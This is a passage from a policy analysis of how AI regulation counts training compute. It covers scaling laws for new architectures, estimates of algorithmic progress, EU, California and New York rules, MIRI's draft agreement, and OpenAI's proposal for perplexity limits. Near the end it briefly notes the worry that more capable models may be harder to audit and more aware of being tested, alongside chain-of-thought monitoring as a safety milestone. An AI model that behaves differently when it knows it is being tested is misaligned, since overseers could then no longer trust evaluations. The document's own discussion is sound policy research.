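Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Kaplan and colleagues trained both kinds on the same data, with passages of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs did as well as transformers with the same number of parameters on tokens near the start of a passage, but they did worse on later tokens, so a test on short passages would have missed most of the difference.

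Small changes to a transformer matter much less. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 at a fixed number of parameters, and the loss changed by only a few per cent. A reviewer therefore does not need to treat every unfamiliar setting as a new method.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google, 2022) tested bigger changes by training over 100 models covering ten designs, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. The designs' ranking changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47). It was behind at the next size, and at the largest its loss was 1.55 against 1.49, despite using more compute per pass. The loss of Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less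 compute, fell by about 3% between two of the larger sizes, while the ordinary transformer's fell by about 8%.

Even a correct forecast of a model's loss could mislead people about how well it handles language tasks. The table shows four models with almost the same loss and their average scores on two collections of language-understanding tests.

| Model | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
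| Transformer (large) | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 |
| Evolved Transformer (large) | 1.62 | 86.2 | 77.1 |
| Funnel Transformer (XL) | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 |
| MLP-Mixer (XL) | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 |

All four models learned from the same text, so their results limit the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that equal loss on identical data means equal capability, even across architectures. The finding may hold for fairly similar designs, but MLP-Mixer, which here mixes information across input tokens without attention, did far worse on the tests. Tay and colleagues point out that SuperGLUE tasks generally require a model to relate parts of its input to each other, and that some designs are poorly equipped for this.

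Tay and colleagues found in 2022 that the ordinary transformer had the best scaling slope overall. But the slopes also reflect how well they scaled up each design. The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Its loss had one of the flattest slopes in the study, although they warned that they had scaled up the largest version badly. Developers have since used mixtures of experts in leading models, including DeepSeek-R1. A reviewer who had used the 2022 slopes to judge mixture-of-experts models in general would have underestimated them.

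### Progress that depends on the size of the run

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the past improvement in training efficiency came from changes in slope. The researchers trained small LSTMs, a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer with several post-2017 improvements removed. Reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

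The two transformers are close to the constant-factor case. Over five orders of magnitude, the difference between their exponents would change the multiplier by less than a factor of two. By these exponents, however, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times to reach a lower one.

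Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. They estimate that efficiency has improved about 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla split of compute between model size and data for 3.7, and the constant-factor improvements combined for 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain depends on the size of the training run.

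The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters and used around 10^17 FLOP, so the total requires extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. With the loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total falls to 485 if the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller than measured, and rises to 35,860 if it is 25% larger. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years tuning transformers and much less time on scaling LSTMs. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the measured advantage was already growing within the experiments.

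The choice of reference method matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and assume that the mixture doubles efficiency at every size. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but does not improve when measured against an ordinary transformer. An applicant who declares effective compute therefore has to name the reference method, and a recent one gives a more useful comparison.

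Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can also overstate their combined effect. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested would have been equivalent to a 21.7-fold increase in compute if their effects had multiplied, but together they were equivalent to a 7.9-fold increase.

### How fast does efficiency improve each year?

A reviewer could try to avoid these details by using an average rate of progress. The most common estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, which pooled results from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly puts the improvement at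 roughly 2- to 6-fold a year.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year, starting from the falling prices of openly available models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4-fold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast the least training compute used to reach each score on a benchmark index has fallen.

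| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years to match a 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The values in the last column, calculated from the yearly rates, span almost three orders of magnitude. They differ partly because the estimates measure different things. A benchmark score can also rise through post-training or distillation, and a count of the model's own training compute largely misses what these contribute. MIRI's rate also depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels.

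MIRI's rate measures how much less compute developers need to catch up with existing models. A reviewer assessing an application at the frontier needs to know how much more capability the same compute now produces. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates these two kinds of progress separately.

The lower estimates are also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some of them by nearly a factor of ten, and better data may explain most of the progress usually credited to algorithms. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han compared data and model designs from 2019 with later ones in small training runs and attributed most of the improvement to the data. They call it naive to conclude from this that work on models mattered much less.

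An average rate also hides how much efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 analysis by the research organisation Forethought, compares two histories using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Along the actual growth in compute from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, with almost all of the gain coming from the switch to transformers. Forethought thinks even this comparison may understate the role of size. It cites one study that found a 7-fold gain from mixtures of experts at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain increased with compute.

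### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in several at once, usually beginning with the tokens it predicts with the highest confidence, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token after another. Open diffusion models generate text about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary models at similar accuracy, and some companies claim a tenfold speedup. However, a widely cited 2025 study by Nie and colleagues concluded that diffusion models need about 16 times the training compute of an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

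*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the 16x figure with about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. The main comparison was at 10^20 FLOP.

| Diffusion model and method of scoring | Training compute needed, relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Whole passage at once, scored over random orders | 17.8 |
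| The same models, scored in the order they actually use | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, with a cheaper architecture | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, same architecture | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, same architecture | 3.0 |

The first change involved no new training. The older score is only an upper limit on the loss, and it averages over random blank-filling orders that the model never uses in practice. The other reductions came from redesigning the model to write block by block, using diffusion within each block. Smaller blocks make it more like an ordinary model but reduce some of the possible speed.

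The scoring method also affects the slope. Wang and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.0618 for the ordinary model and 0.0659 for the whole-passage diffusion model, scored in its own order. Extrapolating these curves to 10^26 FLOP shrinks the diffusion model's disadvantage from 12.8-fold to about 5-fold. With the older scoring, the same diffusion models have an exponent of 0.0623, and the disadvantage at 10^26 FLOP would be about 15-fold. Wang and colleagues deliberately avoid this extrapolation because their fits cover only 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP and a small error in an exponent would change the result greatly. The gap persisted at the one larger budget they tested, 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

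*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that diffusion models match ordinary ones at scale and might overtake them in very large runs, because their fitted loss curves level off at a lower value. Wang and colleagues used a formula with no minimum loss, so their fits cannot settle whether diffusion models would overtake ordinary ones.

The comparison changes again when text is scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared both kinds of model when trained repeatedly on the same data, and estimated how quickly repetition stops helping. The fitted half-life was about 513 passes through the data for diffusion models and 32 for ordinary ones. A multiplier measured on fresh text would therefore be too low for an applicant who has run out of new text and plans to reuse old text.

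At the sizes tested, a reviewer who applied the ordinary curve to a diffusion model trained on fresh text would overestimate its performance, which is safer than underestimating it. Nobody has published a comparison at 10^25 FLOP, so it is not known whether the curve would still overestimate performance at that scale.

### Looped models

A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, so it does more computation with the same parameters. The 6ND formula underestimates this computation because it assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. If the model runs all its layers four times, training takes 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The reviewer would have to ask for the number of loops.

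*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reports that developers have trained looped models with about 3 billion parameters on trillions of tokens, and that these often match much larger ordinary models. Much of that advantage disappears after accounting for the extra compute. At equal training compute, looped models have a higher loss and know fewer facts than ordinary models, but match or beat them on reasoning tests. A forecast based on loss would therefore underestimate their reasoning, which may be the ability that most worries the reviewer.

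*Parcae* (2026) reports a more favourable result for looped models, which had a lower loss than ordinary models with the same compute and scored 1.2 to 2.0 points higher on a set of tests. The result probably differs because *Parcae* also kept the number of parameters the same, so the ordinary models could use extra compute only to train on more data. A developer who is free to build a larger model has a better way to use that compute.

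Users can add more loops after training, as another form of inference compute. *Parcae* found that the gain from extra loops levelled off predictably at every model size tested. If the same holds for larger models, a reviewer could forecast this gain better than most other gains made after training, but the public evidence covers models only up to a few billion parameters.

Some proposed designs would keep learning after release. The compute declared before approval would then cover only the beginning of the model's training, and even a perfect scaling law for the original run would not predict what the model learned from its users.

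### Could a very different design need far less compute?

The transformer is the main precedent for a large jump. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, an LSTM developer in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more compute to match a transformer. They find that past progress was concentrated in a few such transitions, and suggest that future progress may also depend more on new architectures than on refinements. Human learning is another reason to take the possibility seriously. A child learns to talk from far less language than any current model trains on, which shows that data can be used much more efficiently, but not that a computer could do so with fewer operations. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki also expects AI systems to make advances in pre-training, which could speed up the search for new architectures.

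The same precedent supports the opposite view. By Forethought's account, switching from the LSTM to the transformer was equivalent to only about a sixfold increase in compute at 10^15 FLOP, and the larger advantage appeared only in larger runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the best advances it surveyed needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Some gave little benefit in small runs or made the model worse. A small group looking for a method that needs much less compute would struggle to recognise one whose benefit appears only in large runs. The results of Tay and colleagues also show that promising alternatives rarely keep their advantage as they are scaled up.

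MIRI's draft agreement assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year, which is part of its case for restricting research as well as training runs. Forethought concludes that if most efficiency gains appear only in large runs, limiting the size of runs would also hold back those gains, so the limit would remain effective for longer than the 3-fold rate implies. Forethought admits that this inference from past to future is weak, because each increase in compute may make some previously untestable algorithms useful.

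This makes a dangerous model trained on a very small budget less likely, but it is no reason to worry less about an application for a very large run. An applicant planning a run that large has enough compute to benefit from a steeper slope, while the reviewer has only smaller pilots, where the benefit may not show yet. As with the RL methods that started slowly and finished higher, a new architecture that performs worse than the transformer in every pilot may still produce the more capable model. To rule that out, the applicant would have to train both designs at several sizes on the same data and show that the gap between them was not closing.

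## How do laws and proposed agreements count compute from new methods?

A law that regulates AI by compute has to define which operations count toward the total. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each set a threshold in FLOP and impose duties on models or developers above it. A developer that crosses the threshold may have to notify a regulator, publish documents or report incidents, but these laws let it start training without approval. Only proposals, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, would use the total to decide whether a run may begin.

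### What the European Union counts

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

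The general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. The counting rules do not name RL, but RL changes the model's parameters, so it clearly belongs in the total. The compute used to generate the model's attempts during RL presumably counts too, because the attempts are privately generated data. Leaving it out would omit about a quarter of the RL compute, based on approximate operation counts.

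Developers may leave out the compute for:

- training the teacher model used in distillation
- training reward models, which score a model's attempts during RL
- generating synthetic data that is publicly available
- evaluations and safety tests
- experiments that only teach the developer's staff something.

For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model, the first exclusion would leave out the teacher's 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, although the student owed much of its mathematical ability to the teacher. Only the compute used to fine-tune the student and generate its data, about 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP, would count.

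The pre-training of the student's base model would count, because the guidelines include the compute behind any parameters a developer starts from. But Alibaba trained that base model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning and data generation came to 2% at most. Even R1-Zero's RL would have stayed below a third, so another company could have turned DeepSeek's published base model into a reasoning model without becoming its provider.

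The European Commission's guidelines treat all later development by the same provider as part of the original model, so the compute total grows as training continues. The provider can restart the count by training a new student model on the old model's output, because the guidelines exclude the teacher's training compute even when the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. The guidelines would therefore not add up compute across successive rounds of self-improvement if each round began with a fresh network.

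The guidelines work better for unfamiliar architectures. They recommend the formula 6ND only for some large transformers that use every parameter to process each token. For other networks, the developer multiplies the operations in one full training pass by the number of passes, which accounts for the repeated layers of a looped model. Estimates should be accurate to within 30%. That margin is reasonable for counting operations, but it is far smaller than the uncertainty about how much capability an unfamiliar method will get from a given amount of compute.

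### Forecasts that can only lower the burden

A developer has to estimate its total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft, but it can continue training throughout.

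The developer may argue in its notification that the model will be less capable than the most advanced models despite its compute. The Commission invites the developer to submit forecast benchmark results as evidence, including forecasts from scaling analyses, and recommends that it describe the model's architecture, data and training techniques. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

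This is close to the forecast an approval system would need, but the developer submits it only to escape regulation. If a new method is expected to produce unusually high capability from 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer has no duty to forecast that. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but it would first have to find out about the model.

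The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks through delegated acts, secondary legislation that updates parts of the Act. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. In April 2026, the Commission's FAQ still listed the original threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP and explicitly counts compute used for fine-tuning, RL and other material modifications. It does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data or train a teacher model. Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From January 2027, the state's Department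 of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to enact them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and a similar revenue test, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a separate rule for distillation, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's student would have fallen far below that threshold. Generating the data took about $10,000 of chip time, and fine-tuning would have cost a few thousand dollars more at the same hourly rate. The teacher, R1, was also well below 10^26 FLOP.

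The table compares the rules in Europe and California with MIRI's draft agreement.

| | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^22 for approval, 10^24 for a ban, 10^23 for post-training |
| RL and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted, unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Apparently not counted, but the method needs approval |
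| Training the teacher model | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Inference after release | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Main duty | Notify, evaluate, manage risks | Publish reports, report incidents | Get approval before the run |
| Who can change the threshold | Commission | Legislature | Technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |

### How MIRI's draft treats an unfamiliar method

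Scher and colleagues propose limits that would have ruled out models already in use. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the level at which the draft would ban training. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded that level. Many of them are freely available and nobody could recall them, so the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant to stop people from substantially retraining them. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps all three limits.

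The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, whether by current techniques or other ways of searching and learning. The definition explicitly includes RL, fine-tuning and repeated self-play. A developer therefore could not avoid the limits by inventing a new way to optimise parameters. But generating text for another model to learn from does not change any parameters, so the compute used to generate it appears not to count towards the total.

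Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the training code against it. The list would cover architectures, training algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data, so the restriction would apply to synthetic data even if the FLOP count did not include it. Prompting and other techniques that leave the parameters unchanged would not need to be on the list.

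With the list, a reviewer does not have to predict what an unfamiliar method will do at 10^23 FLOP, because the run is not allowed until the technical body approves the method. Scher and colleagues don't say what evidence would justify adding a technique. Producing that evidence could be illegal, because the draft restricts research that would greatly increase the capability of general-purpose AI or reduce the compute it needs. The technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Unless it allowed some pilot runs, the list would stay close to the methods known when the agreement began.

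The list would also have to be detailed. If it allowed "reinforcement learning" in general, an applicant could switch to the larger batches or longer chains of thought that raised the ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments. The draft lets the technical body approve a set of small changes to each run in advance, but the body would need to know which changes really are small.

Developers could train below 10^22 FLOP without reporting anything, and only the research restrictions would apply. A run at that threshold takes about a week on 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues justify the restrictions partly by the risk of sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They warn that methods that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference could arrive with little warning. The restrictions would also cover training spread across unmonitored sites,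 training designed to evade the limits, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

Enforcing this would mean monitoring people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and propose interviews, whistleblower protection and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Large secret projects would probably attract attention, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers working on a different approach with ordinary hardware would be much harder to find. A compute limit would also help least in that case.

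If a new method appeared, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the FLOP limits, reduce the size of cluster that people may own without monitoring, or widen the research restrictions. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved them, and either country could block approval. The technical body would also test models from approved runs to see whether the limits were still low enough, and would watch for new prompting techniques that made old models more capable.

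The draft has no equivalent control over inference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could already cause catastrophic harm just by being used, governments would have to supervise inference too, by more invasive means. In August 2025 they saw no obvious sign that inference with existing models could substantially advance superintelligence. That judgement predates the 2026 models whose performance in the UK government's cyber tests kept improving as they used more tokens, up to 100 million.

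### Epoch's objections, and what remains of the case for compute

Epoch AI raised three objections to existing compute rules in an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so adding up the stages did little harm, but pre-training's share is no longer that high.

Epoch's first objection is that one FLOP can add much more capability than another. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on the science test GPQA Diamond, and o1 scored 77% at its high reasoning setting. Epoch thinks o1's extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. The example is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also used more inference compute on the test.

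Epoch also objects that developers use compute in ways that many rules leave out. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, which Epoch calls an extreme case. Kimi K2's developers had models build training environments, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes. OpenAI researchers partly credited their 2025 gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad to models that judged answers. The European rules count much of the compute used to generate data but exclude compute used to train models that judge answers.

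The remaining objection is that tools and inference can add capability after training without changing the compute total. Ansari found that the AI Act, the UK's emerging code of practice and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, all left inference out of their thresholds.

Epoch writes that periodic changes to the threshold would be enough if pre-training were simply getting more efficient. Such changes are unlikely to be enough when developers keep adding new kinds of training, because nobody has a good understanding of how much each kind contributes or how they interact.

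Epoch nevertheless defends compute as a first filter, for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler. It adds that compute figures are comparable between companies, and that the most capable models will probably still come from the developers that spend the most on compute. Ansari similarly argues that compute thresholds are necessary as a first screen but cannot govern what happens after training.

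How well a compute threshold works depends on where governments set it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The fine-tuning of DeepSeek's student model would exceed the lowest threshold but fall below the highest by a factor of 4,000. The s1 model's fine-tuning took at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, which is below even the lowest threshold. A threshold low enough to include it would apply to less than half an hour's work on 16 chips. Compute thresholds are therefore a plausible way to identify frontier runs that use a new method, but they are poor at detecting changes to existing models that take little compute.

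### Counting all the compute

The European guidelines' count is already fairly complete. A stricter version would add the compute behind reward models, teacher models and public synthetic data. This would close some loopholes, such as publishing a synthetic dataset and then leaving its compute out of the total. But a company that buys access to a teacher model may be unable to find out the teacher's training compute, as with s1 and Gemini. It also can't tell how much compute went into synthetic text it found on the web, which is partly why the Commission excludes public data.

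A complete total would also be less informative. One applicant might declare 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 FLOP of RL. Another might declare 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 10^23 FLOP for rewriting web pages. Their totals would be equal, but the reviewer would have no reason to expect similar models. Separate entries for each stage would show the difference and still let inspectors check the sum against the applicant's chips.

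### A separate limit for post-training

A separate limit would cover a small but important RL run even when pre-training made up most of the total. R1-Zero shows how hard it would be to set that limit. Khatri and colleagues put its RL at 3.75% of pre-training, measured in GPU-hours, while Epoch puts it at a fifth. For a base model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, those shares come to about 1.1 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The first figure is probably too high as a count of operations, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pre-training. The run might therefore have been within MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP or six times the limit, even though the developer had published unusually detailed results.

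Distillation would easily pass under MIRI's draft. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's student took 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a fortieth of the draft's post-training limit and a quarter of the level at which it requires a report. The draft sets the limit for each run and does not specify whether successive runs count together. Inspectors could refuse a series of runs that each exceeded 10^22 FLOP, but a hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would need no approval individually and would total nine times the limit. To prevent this, a reviewer would have to rely on the ban on training methods designed to evade the thresholds, or keep a total for each model.

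### Ord's lower threshold for models that use much inference

Ord's threshold is 10^24 FLOP for models trained to make use of heavy inference and 10^26 FLOP for all others. Under his rule of thumb, a model would need about 700 times its usual inference compute to make up for this 100-fold difference, though the right gap between the thresholds would depend on the task.

An advantage of the proposal is that the reviewer could apply it before training, by checking the training plan for RL on long attempts. Including inference in the total instead would make the rule depend on how people use a model, but Ord points out that existing thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of them.

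But the two categories have become hard to separate. RL for reasoning is now a standard part of frontier training, so most frontier models would fall under the lower threshold and the higher one would hardly matter. A developer could also keep a model in the ordinary category by publishing its parameters and leaving the reasoning training to others. The s1 experiment showed how little compute that training can take. For an openly released model, the reviewer would have to assume that someone will add it, and so apply the lower threshold.

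### Multipliers for more efficient methods

A regulator could instead convert the declared total into effective compute. If RL gives R1-Zero the performance of a model with ten times the pre-training compute, the rule might give each RL FLOP extra weight. That weight would have to be 240 if RL used 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, or 45 if it used a fifth as much. On a task where reasoning does not help, the right weight would be close to zero. An applicant could defend any of these weights, and an inspector could no longer verify the declared total from the chips.

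Another approach is to keep the same count and lower the threshold as methods improve. MIRI's draft provides for a full review every three years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22 by the first review to keep excluding models of the same capability. The limit would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^23 at 2.1-fold a year, and to less than 5 × 10^18 at MIRI's estimate of 60-fold. Three years is too long to wait, so the technical body's power to act sooner matters. Scholefield and colleagues report other suggested intervals, from yearly meetings of the treaty's members to reviews every couple of months.

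Frequent reviews help with steady progress, but they help less when a single applicant has a method ten times as efficient as everyone else's. The regulator would then need the same side-by-side pilot runs as for a new architecture, and those would not fit into a general counting rule.

### Triggers based on the developer

Epoch AI suggests governments could regulate organisations, which would avoid disputes about what counts as training compute. Under a pure version of this approach, a company above a certain size would have to disclose all its significant training runs, whatever method they used. Requirements for security, incident reporting and internal safety procedures fit well here, because a company can meet them without knowing how capable its next model will be.

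California's revenue test adds duties for large companies, but it applies only to those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If a large developer found a way to train a model with only 10^24 FLOP, its revenue would not bring that model under the law.

Revenue is also a weak sign of what a laboratory can do. A start-up with no product has no revenue, even if investors have given it billions of dollars. Research spending or access to chips would be a better measure for an approval system, though a company could divide either among affiliates unless the rule combined the affiliates' totals, as California does with revenue.

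MIRI's draft has a similar trigger based on hardware. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility, regardless of the planned method. Sixteen chips at full speed would take about two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit, so the rule would slow a very large secret run. But Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored.

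## Would a measured result be a better yardstick than compute?

A FLOP threshold measures the compute used to train a model, but regulators could measure the trained model itself. The most prominent proposal for this is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to compare their models by log-perplexity, the loss on held-out text, and to agree on limits that none will cross until they can understand and monitor their models better.

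### OpenAI's figures and its proposal

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, which are models that have finished pre-training but not started post-training. Leading developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets. The loss is measured on a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that the company prefers private code to public tests because models trained on much of the internet have often seen the public test questions, or close variants of them, so a better score may only reflect memorization.

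| Log-perplexity | Model | Average probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Productive use of chains of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | An internal upgrade | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
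| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | 50% to 51% | Further major capabilities, still unknown |

The probabilities are geometric averages and assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms. They rise by only a few points from row to row, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He doesn't know what to expect at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, except that models will probably be harder to audit and more aware of being tested.

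The loss fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes most of the fall to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has helped design its newest models. OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the upgrade to 0.76 suddenly brought a run of solutions. Because of this, Pachocki worries that research on pre-training could see a similar run of advances as soon as 2027, too quickly for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

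He therefore proposes an industry standard that sets a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and a concrete milestone that developers must reach before they exceed it. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. On 30 November OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. It called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and said the conditions for exceeding the first limit should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

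The Standard reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also backed common limits. But nobody has yet put a number on the first limit. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the milestone, the way to measure it and the body that would verify it are all undecided.

### Why a better method shows up in the loss

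If a new architecture needs a third of the compute to reach a given loss, the declared FLOP falls by two-thirds and the loss stays the same. Better data, such as rewritten web pages, has the same effect.

A FLOP threshold therefore has to fall as methods improve, while a limit on loss can stay the same. This advantage would grow if Pachocki's avalanche happened, because a sudden tenfold gain in efficiency would make a FLOP threshold ten times too lenient.

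Some independent researchers find this persuasive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected reactions from staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. One, writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, was unsure that perplexity was exactly right but thought it much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Another, Ajeya Cotra, called perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits on.

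### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

Loss is much less informative about RL and inference. When loss is measured, the base model can't write out its reasoning before predicting each token, so the result doesn't reflect abilities that depend on thousands of tokens of reasoning. RL trains a model to score well on problems, which can fail to improve its predictions of ordinary text or even make them worse. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity.

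OpenAI's chart shows how large this omission can be. As Mowshowitz reads it, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss, although they were almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for the larger GPT-4.5. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

If regulators in 2023 had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss, then on this reading they would have allowed every reasoning model up to GPT-5.2 and probably stopped GPT-4.5. Yet many observers found GPT-4.5 disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that, despite GPT-4.5's low loss on code, OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

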